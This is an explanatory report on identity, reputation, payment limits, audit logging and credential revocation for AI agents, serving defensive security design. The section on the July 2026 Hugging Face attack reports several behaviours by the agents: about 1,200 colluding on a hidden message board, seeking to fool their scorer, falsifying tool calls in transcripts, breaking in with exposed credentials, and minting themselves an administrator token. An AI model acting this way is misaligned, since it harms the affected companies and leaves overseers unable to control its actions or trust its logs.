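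Anduin rates a seller the assistant has never used by finding other customers of the businesses the assistant already pays and checking whether they also pay that seller. Suppose the assistant has paid a hotel agent $4. One other customer has paid the hotel agent and a ticket seller $8 each, and another has paid them $1 each. An ordinary maximum flow gives the ticket seller a score of 4, because only $4 can leave the assistant. This produces many ties, so Ramji and colleagues also tested an amplified version, which multiplies the assistant's $4 by the number of customers who link the hotel agent to the seller. With two such customers, the limit rises to $8 and the score to 8.

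A false seller's score provably cannot exceed the amount its operator has paid to businesses the buyer already uses. Payments among the operator's own agents cost only transaction fees but add nothing to the score.

To test the rankings, Ramji and colleagues took 90 days of payments and looked at which new seller each buyer paid next. They then added a simulated attacker to the records and calculated the least it would have to spend.

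| Ranking method | Buyer's real next choice ranked first | Cost of first place for all buyers | Cost of a top-25 place for all buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of customers shared with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin predicts about as well as counting shared customers but costs 23 times as much to manipulate. Counting all customers predicts poorly. It makes first place very expensive to take, because the attacker has to overtake one hugely popular service, but the places below it are cheap.

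Ranking first for all the tested buyers at once costs $8,259, or 20% of everything they spent, which is the paper's headline figure. A place in the top 25 costs only 1.3% of their spending, so an assistant that picks from a long list gets much less protection. An attacker can also target a single buyer. Ranking first for the biggest one costs $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending.

These figures come from the 813 buyers, fewer than 1% of the 136,646 in the 90-day period, who paid a suitable new seller within the next month. They spent about $51 each on average, and manipulating the ranking cost about $10 for each of them. An attacker who sold one of them a worthless $345 ticket would more than recover that cost, although manipulation would also cost more in a market where buyers regularly spent that much.

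The proof assumes that the attacker controls no business the buyer already pays and that no honest customer has paid the false seller. It therefore does not cover a swindler who serves real customers well for six months and then starts cheating. The costs also include all the money the attacker pays to honest businesses, but an attacker who can use what it buys loses less than that.

Honest newcomers have a harder time because a buyer with no payment history gets no ratings, and a new seller has no score until a customer with the right connections tries it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a list of approved sellers. Such a list brings back a trusted authority, at least for the first purchase.

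### AgentValve limits the money at risk

A good ranking can still lead to a bad purchase. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, use trust links to decide whether a payment may go ahead at all. For the flight booking, it would work like this:

1. The assistant finds one or more paths of trust to the seller that can together carry the price.
2. A program on a blockchain checks the paths, transfers the money and reserves that amount on every link used. No other payment can use the reserved amount.
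3. The assistant reports how the purchase went. A good report frees the reserved amounts and creates a direct link from the assistant to the seller worth the price. A neutral report only frees them. A bad report removes them permanently.
4. If the assistant reports nothing before a deadline, the system treats the result as neutral.

Because payments can't share the same reserved amount, honest buyers can never have more at risk at once than the combined limits of the links from honest agents to dishonest ones. In the earlier example, the swindler's sellers together could hold at most $15 in unresolved payments.

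Zhang, Luo and Kate added up to 10,000 fake identities to a graph based on Ethereum payments, and the amount at risk stayed at the limit. Two systems that counted feedback or reported sales allowed 10,000 times as much. The difference is less striking than it looks because the researchers set up both of those systems to allow the full limit for each fake identity.

The limit caps losses at any one moment but not the total over time. If the traveller doesn't discover that the ticket is worthless until they reach the airport, the deadline may have passed weeks earlier. The links will have recovered their full value by then, and the swindler can use them to cheat someone else. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to notice fraud, but it also ties up honest agents' trust for longer.

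Attackers can also pose as buyers, pay honest sellers and file bad reports to destroy the links along the path. AgentValve limits this damage to (H − 1) times what the attackers have paid honest agents, where H is the maximum number of links allowed in a path. If H is 6, every $10 paid can destroy at most $50 of trust between honest agents. An attacker can also reserve links, wait for the deadline and reserve them again, which blocks honest buyers without destroying anything. Zhang, Luo and Kate leave better protection against this to future work.

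#### What honest users pay

AgentValve starts from a set of agents that everyone assumes to be honest, so it also needs a trusted authority. A new seller gets its first link from one of these agents by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's limit. For example, a seller that wants to accept $345 from a stranger must first pay $345. It could start with small sales and build up trust from good reports, but an airline can't do this because it doesn't sell tickets for as little as $5. Starting is easier for new buyers, who can make a first payment through a trusted agent if that agent's link to the seller is large enough.

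The system also rejects many honest payments when the network is sparse. On the Ethereum graph, which had 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, it accepted only half of the test payments when paths could be up to ten links long. Another 44% would have failed with any limit on path length. On denser artificial networks, it accepted nearly all payments if they could use several long paths.

A payment over a single direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in blockchain fees. This is reasonable when buying a flight, but it is 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment.

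### Fees and deposits

A simpler way to make identities scarce is to charge for them:

| Charge for each agent | Honest user with one agent | Attacker with 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0027, the cost of a rating on Base | Less than a cent | $2.70 |
| $1 registration fee | $1 | $1,000 |
| $50 deposit, returned after a year | $2.50 in lost interest at 5% | $2,500 in lost interest, and up to $50,000 if caught |

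The attacker pays a thousand times more in total, but the same amount per agent. A fee therefore deters an attack only if it exceeds what each fake agent can earn. A $1 fee could make flooding or false reviews unprofitable, but it would hardly deter a seller that can take $345 for a worthless ticket and then return under a new name. Reid and colleagues warn that cheats can return this way in open environments. A fee high enough to stop that seller would also keep out most honest newcomers.

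A deposit costs honest users less because they get it back. If a fake agent can steal g, pays a fee F, and loses its deposit D with probability p, its expected profit is:

profit = g − F − pD

With g = $345, F = $1 and a 50% chance of being caught, the deposit must be more than $688 to make cheating unprofitable. If the chance is 10%, the deposit must be more than $3,440. A deposit therefore works only if someone can reliably identify cheating. Whoever decides disputes becomes another trusted authority, and might take an honest seller's deposit by mistake.

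Registration fees fall most heavily on people with little money, but they also affect honest companies with many agents. If an assistant's maker registers a separate agent for each of a million users, a $1 fee costs it $1 million. A site could keep the fee close to zero in normal times and raise it when registrations surge, but then honest users who register during an attack pay more.

Puzzles like Douceur's require computing time instead of money, so they need no payment system. But an attacker with rented servers can solve them far more easily than a traveller's phone can, and they also drain the phone's battery.

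### Rate limits and queues

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes how an attacker can flood a service by creating many agents to use up its storage and bandwidth, so that other users can't reach it. The attacker doesn't need to deceive anyone about reputation to do this.

An attacker can get around a rate limit on each agent by running many agents. If the airline allows each agent ten requests a minute, 10,000 fake agents can send 100,000. The airline can instead limit each operator, for example by counting all requests signed by one company together. The attacker would then need 10,000 domains, which cost money, to send as many requests. But a flat limit per operator would give an assistant with a million users the same allowance as one with ten, so the airline would have to raise the limit for operators with a good record. New companies would start with the lowest allowance.

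A queue like the one Lù and colleagues proposed for AWIs keeps the site running but doesn't determine who should get the places. If the queue picks at random from 100 honest agents and 9,900 fakes, the honest agents get 1% of the places and most travellers can't book.

Queues therefore work better when attackers can get only a limited number of places. The airline could give each operator its own queue and serve the queues in turn, so that a swarm of agents from one operator mostly delays itself. It should also set short time limits for unfinished tasks, since an agent that opens a booking and never answers would otherwise keep its place. It could also require a small deposit to hold a seat, so that attackers can't use thousands of fake customers to block a flight for free.

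### Proof that a distinct person stands behind an agent

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer. A network could use these credentials to count all of a person's agents as one, however many copies that person runs.

The issuer first checks the person, perhaps with a passport, a face or eye scan, or a visit to an office, and signs a secret number that only the person's device knows. When the person's agent visits a site, it computes a pseudonym from the secret and the site's name:

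pseudonym = hash(secret, site name)

The agent also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer signed the secret. The site learns neither the secret nor the person's name. Two agents with the same owner produce the same pseudonym on that site, so the site can count them as one customer, but their pseudonym is different on other sites.

The main privacy objection is that the issuer must keep some record of everyone it accepts, so that it can compare new applicants with them and refuse second applications. If it stores eye scans that later leak, people can't replace them. Governments could also demand the records. Supporters can reply that the issuer doesn't need to know which sites people visit and can store a protected template instead of the scan itself. This reduces the danger, but people must still trust the issuer's security.

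Sites might also demand proof of personhood for things that don't need it, such as reading a page about an illness. A permanent pseudonym lets a site record everything a person does there, even without knowing their name, and someone it bans by mistake can't start again. Adding the year to the hash would give everyone a new pseudonym each January, though cheats could then also start again once a year.

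Some people can't pass the check because they lack documents, live far from an office, or have a disability that prevents a scan from working. The system may also mistake them for someone who has already applied. If many sites require the credential, a single refusal could shut them out of much of the agentic web. Sites could accept several issuers that rely on different evidence, or let people leave a deposit instead. Accepting five issuers would allow one person up to five identities, which is still far fewer than a thousand.

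People can also let others use their credentials. If they charge $5 each, a swindler can pose as a thousand different customers for $5,000. The owner's device could require a new fingerprint scan for each use, but this would make it hard for an agent to work while its owner is asleep. Ramji and colleagues add that such credentials don't indicate the quality of a service and that identity standards made for humans fit autonomous agents poorly. For instance, an airline's booking agent acts for a company, and one person can own many companies.

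An airline therefore has little reason to ask for proof of personhood when a traveller pays for a seat, because the price already limits how many seats a swarm can take. It has more reason to ask when it gives something away, such as a free trial or a welcome bonus, or when it publishes reviews that readers will assume come from different people.

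## Log actions, revoke credentials and trace abuse

Some failures will get past all these checks. The traveller might ask for a Saturday flight and receive a ticket for Sunday. The assistant's maker, the booking company, the payment service and the airline each keep their own records and may blame one another. To settle the dispute, an investigator has to find out which agent changed the date, who it was acting for, under which grant and on what input.

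### What a record must contain

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a format for A2A audit records. Each record contains the time, the calling and receiving agents, the task, the skill, the caller's permissions and the outcome. It also includes an ID for the whole job and the ID of the task that led to the current one, so an investigator can follow the job from agent to agent. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* also records the model and a hash of the input to each tool.

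For the disputed ticket, the companies would need records like these:

| Question | Record | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The running copy, its operator and its model | The assistant's maker and the booking company |
| For whom? | The traveller's name or pseudonym | Whoever holds the traveller's signed grant |
| Under which grant? | A hash of every grant in the chain | The payment service |
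| On what input? | A hash of each message, and the full text | Both the sender and the receiver |
| What happened? | The reservation, the charge and any refused requests | The airline and the payment service |

The investigator first checks that the assistant's maker and the booking company recorded the same hash for the assistant's request, which would show that they agree on what it sent. If the request was for Saturday, the mistake happened at the booking company or later. If it was for Sunday but the traveller's signed grant allows only Saturday, the assistant made the mistake. At least one company must keep the full text of the request, because the investigator can check the text against the hash but can't recover it from the hash. The guide also calls for logging the access token, but anyone who stole the log could use the tokens that still worked, so it is safer to log a hash of the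 token.

Every company must use the same job number. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the records consistent, but on an open network no single operator runs that software for everyone. In the system that *Auditable Agents* (2026) examined, signed records identified the agent that acted and its session, but only part of the chain of delegation above that agent. Checking and recording each action took less than 10 milliseconds, so speed was not the obstacle.

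### Tamper-evident logs and signed receipts

In ATI's log, each entry includes the hash of the one before, and the organisation signs it:

hᵢ = hash(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone edits or deletes an entry in the middle of the log, the next entry no longer matches. But deleting the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that still matches, and a company that holds the signing key can rewrite its whole log. The company can guard against both by regularly sending the latest hash to an outsider, such as a business partner or a public log.

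Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that owners should not have to rely on logs written by an agent or its operator, because whoever compromises the agent may also control its log. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service that receives a request signs the record. For the flight booking, it would work like this:

1. The issuer of the assistant's access token includes the traveller's public encryption key in the token and signs it.
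2. The assistant presents the token to the airline, which verifies it and handles the request.
3. The airline writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
4. The airline encrypts the receipt so that only the traveller can read it, signs it and publishes it in a public log.
5. The traveller finds the receipt by the token's hash, checks the airline's signature and decrypts it.

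The assistant cannot forge the receipt because it does not have the airline's signing key. The public log also records when it received each receipt, so anyone who later steals the airline's key cannot pass off new receipts as old ones.

The airline's receipt can show that the assistant asked for Sunday but not why, so it cannot disprove a claim by the assistant's operator that the traveller changed the date. If a hidden instruction on a web page caused the change, only the assistant's log would contain that page, and the operator could omit or replace it. Publishing hashes frequently makes it harder for the operator to invent a story after a dispute begins, but the operator can still record false information from the start.

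Sello also depends on honest services. If the traveller buys a worthless ticket, the swindler may run the service that signs the receipt and can record the sale as a success. Receipts from the payment service and the airline would be better evidence. Figuera acknowledges that an agent leaves no receipts if it avoids services that issue them, and that services currently have no reason to start issuing them.

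### How to revoke a credential

An issuer has four main ways to stop other companies from accepting a stolen token.

If tokens are short-lived, the issuer can cut off an agent by refusing to renew its token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* suggests a lifetime of about five minutes. A thief can still use a stolen token until it expires, and honest agents have to contact the issuer often.

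With a revocation list, the issuer publishes the ID numbers of cancelled tokens, and services download the list at intervals. The issuer doesn't learn where anyone uses a token, but a service that updates its list every hour may accept a cancelled token for up to an hour.

With a live status check, the service checks the token with the issuer before accepting it, so revocation takes effect at the next request. According to the same proposal, the extra delay is acceptable in most cases. But the issuer can see which services the traveller's assistant visits, and each service needs a rule for when the issuer doesn't answer. Accepting the token anyway lets an attacker block the check and keep using a revoked token, while refusing it means that an outage at the issuer also stops honest customers.

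With pushed alerts, the issuer notifies services as soon as it cancels a token. This is fast, but the issuer must know which services to notify, and each service must then act on the alert. A booking may already be under way, or another of the airline's servers may still treat the token as valid. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) addresses this problem. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) addresses a similar one, in which delegated work is still running when the revocation arrives.

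These methods work best together. For a stolen assistant token, the steps could be:

1. The issuer marks the token as cancelled and refuses to renew it.
2. It alerts every service that it knows has accepted the token, and adds the token to its public list for the others.
3. Services check the list before they quote a fare, and check live before they take a payment or cancel a flight.
4. Each service stops unfinished work that depends on the token and confirms this to the issuer.
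5. If the thief may have copied a private key, its owner replaces the key as well.

None of this undoes a completed purchase, which the traveller would have to dispute separately.

### How many actions a stolen token allows

Suppose a thief takes a token just after its issue. If the token lasts for time L, detection takes D, the revocation takes P to reach services, and the thief performs r actions an hour, then:

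number of actions ≤ r × min(L, D + P)

The July attack on Hugging Face gives a realistic value for r. According to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions over 108 hours, or 163 an hour. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 for the busiest day, or 320 an hour. At that higher rate:

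| Token lifetime | Revocation takes effect after 10 minutes | After 1 day | After 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 27 actions | 27 | 27 |
| 1 hour | 53 | 320 | 320 |
| 30 days | 53 | 7,680 | 23,040 |

Short token lifetimes help most when detection is slow, but they help much less if the thief can renew the token, for example by controlling the assistant. The thief could then keep acting until revocation takes effect, so even five-minute tokens would allow 23,040 actions in three days.

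The rate is only a rough guide because it comes from many agents using many credentials. The number of actions also doesn't measure the damage, since a single action can cancel the traveller's flight.

### Revoking a grant and everything that depends on it

Suppose the traveller revokes the assistant's $400 grant after the assistant has passed $360 of it to the booking agent. The booking agent's grant has not expired, and its signature is still valid. If the payment service checks only that grant, it will charge a traveller who has withdrawn permission. The service therefore has to check that every grant in the chain is still in force, which takes longer as the chain grows.

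Trying to cancel everything below a revoked grant can also remove too many permissions or too few, as *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) describes. Suppose the traveller has also authorised a calendar agent, and both it and the assistant have authorised the booking agent to change the flight. If the assistant withdraws its grant, the booking agent should keep the permission it has from the calendar agent, but a simple cascade would remove that too. If the booking agent has passed its authority to another company's agent, and the first company cancels only the grants in its own records, the other company's agent may keep using that authority.

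Liu and colleagues' rule is that an agent loses a permission only if no valid chain of grants still connects it to someone entitled to give that permission. If G is the network of grants and e is the revoked one:

agents that lose authority = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here, reach(G) is the set of agents that a valid chain reaches, and the backslash means "except those in". Software must process simultaneous revocations together. If the assistant and the calendar agent both withdraw their grants, the booking agent should lose its permission. A program that processed each withdrawal separately would find another valid grant each time and revoke nothing.

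Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 500 runs of 25 workflows built with LangGraph. In 13 of the workflows, at least one agent had authority from several sources, and in 8 an agent was shared across organisations. A simple cascade wrongly cut off shared agents in 320 cases, and VERA preserved them all. The researchers chose the workflows, so these figures don't show how often the problem arises in practice.

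Under VERA's rule, any one valid grant is enough, so it would not suit a purchase that needs two people's approval. The rule also relies on other systems to deliver revocations, and a service that hasn't received one will still accept the revoked grant. After a key theft, the owner should revoke all the agent's grants, because the thief can use any of them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents began their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face with working credentials. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR staff and a Redwood Research colleague spent six days at OpenAI.

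During an OpenAI cybersecurity test that included some impossible tasks, roughly 1,200 agents found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Many were looking for ways to fool the program they believed would score them, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found two working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. OpenAI's own report counts 14 exposed credentials. About 700 agents joined the attack and then used flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get further in.

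Hugging Face revoked the agents' access on 13 July, about three days after the agents found the credentials. The attack had slowed by then because many agents, including its main coordinators, had stopped at the same time early on 12 July. METR could not establish why they stopped.

It took another week to identify the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an attack by an autonomous agent, but the company didn't know which model was behind it. According to OpenAI, an alert on 19 July led its staff to files that the agents had stored with another company. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server, and the two companies traced the attack by matching these identifiers across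 their separate records.

#### What better identity and logs would have changed

Key-bound tokens would have made the exposed credentials useless to an agent without the matching private keys. This would have blocked the agents' first way in, but they were also good at finding software flaws and might have found another way in.

OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for the internal service that agents first turned into a message board in May. Separate credentials for each agent would have made the agents easier to trace and block, but an agent with its own valid credential could still have left messages on the service.

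More logging would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged earlier activity of the same kind. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents' own transcripts were also unreliable. METR found that about 7% of them contained falsified tool calls, in which the transcript showed one command but the agent had run another. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the scorer, not investigators. But METR could not rule out subtler falsification, so a service outside the agents' control should keep a separate record.

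The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the times. Most transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read them, at a cost of about $400,000 in model credits, and those agents made mistakes. A company that logs everything also needs a way to find the few entries that matter.

### The breach notice in Spain

On 14 September 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach attributed to an AI agent. According to The Straits Times' *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report*, the agent logged in to an organisation's system, searched for weaknesses, altered personal data and viewed invoices. The agent used a widely known language model, which the AEPD did not name.

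The account comes from the affected organisation, and the agency was still reviewing it. The breach is the first of its kind reported to the agency, although Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* calls it the country's first. The agency said that one case does not establish a trend.

The agency believes a third party used the agent as a tool, with little human involvement. This differs from the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI did not intend. The organisation's logs could show which account logged in and what it changed, but not normally whether a person or a model chose each step. The agency has not published the evidence that an agent was responsible. It mostly gives familiar advice, such as limiting access and fixing vulnerabilities, but it also wants organisations to review how quickly they can respond.

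### Credentials left behind by retired agents

A company may stop using an agent but leave its keys, tokens and permissions active. A thief who uses them is unlikely to be noticed, because nobody is watching that agent any more. Biometric Update reports that the Kantara Initiative has identified such orphaned identities and dormant credentials as risks for agents.

Kantara Initiative's *The Digital Identity Risk Universe* (2026) lists the risks of agents separately because agents differ so much from people. Some exist for only seconds, and a company can create or copy them in huge numbers, so it may struggle to issue and cancel permissions quickly enough. The framework assigns each risk to one or more of six groups: the companies that deploy agents, those that build them, those that supply models, the people whose goals the agents serve, the users, and the outside parties they deal with.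 It also emphasises recording who owns each decision. It does not rate the risks or assess remedies, so a company can use it to check for gaps but not to decide what to fix first.

To retire the traveller's assistant safely, its maker would need to delete the program, cancel its tokens and grants, remove its directory entries and destroy its private keys. The maker should keep the public keys, because investigators need them to verify old signatures. It should also account for backups, since restoring one could bring back a credential that still works.

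Automatic expiry helps when a company forgets a step in revoking credentials. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an earlier design called Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which a parent agent must regularly prove that it is still running. If the proofs stop, the agents below it lose their authority after a limited time. A network failure could also block the proofs, so a short limit would sometimes cut off honest agents.

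Letting tokens expire or cancelling them one by one achieves little until a company replaces a stolen signing key, because whoever holds the key can issue new tokens. On 19 July, agents running another internal OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to issue themselves a new administrator token, which the service accepted.

### Traceability and privacy

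Logs detailed enough to settle a dispute can also expose a traveller's private information. The Singapore Consensus advises developers to record an agent's inputs, outputs and reasoning. For one trip, these could include a passport number, a medical need and the reason for travelling. According to Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*, the AEPD's February 2026 guidance, *Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos*, calls for limits on logs and memory, pseudonyms in records and set retention periods.

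The two sets of advice are partly compatible. The airline could keep the full messages until the dispute period ends, then replace them with hashes. But a plain hash does not hide a nine-digit passport number, because an ordinary computer can quickly try all billion possibilities. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Sello encrypts the contents of each receipt, but not the token's hash or the identifier of the service's key. If the assistant used one token at an airline and a clinic, anyone reading the public log could link the two visits. Using a different token for each service would prevent this.

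#### Revealing a name only after abuse

An issuer that knows who is behind each pseudonym could disclose a name with or without a court order. Cryptographers have developed ways to limit this power.

For some kinds of abuse, the name can come out automatically. Suppose an airline lets each traveller hold one seat for free. The assistant has a single-use pass containing the traveller's identity as a number n and a secret random number k. When it uses the pass, the airline sends a random number c, and the assistant answers with:

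y = n + kc

The assistant also proves, without revealing n or k, that it calculated the answer correctly. One answer reveals nothing about n, because real systems use arithmetic in which every possible n fits some k, but anyone with answers for two different values of c can calculate n. If c = 3 gives 41 and c = 5 gives 55, then k = (55 − 41) / (5 − 3) = 7 and n = 41 − 7 × 3 = 20. Cryptographers devised this method to catch people who spend the same digital coin twice. The method needs no judge, but an honest assistant that answers a second number after a crash would also expose its owner.

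Someone has to judge the evidence when an agent sells a worthless ticket, because the sale doesn't break a simple counting rule. The seller's agent could trade under a pseudonym and attach its operator's name, encrypted so that any three of five independent trustees can decrypt it together. A zero-knowledge proof would show that the encrypted name is the one an issuer checked. The defrauded traveller would send the trustees the seller's signed ticket and the airline's signed statement that no such booking exists. If three trustees found this evidence convincing, they would reveal the name.

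Three dishonest trustees could also open names in secret, and a government could pressure all five. Spreading them across countries makes both harder but slows legitimate requests. The name may also belong to someone the swindler paid to register.
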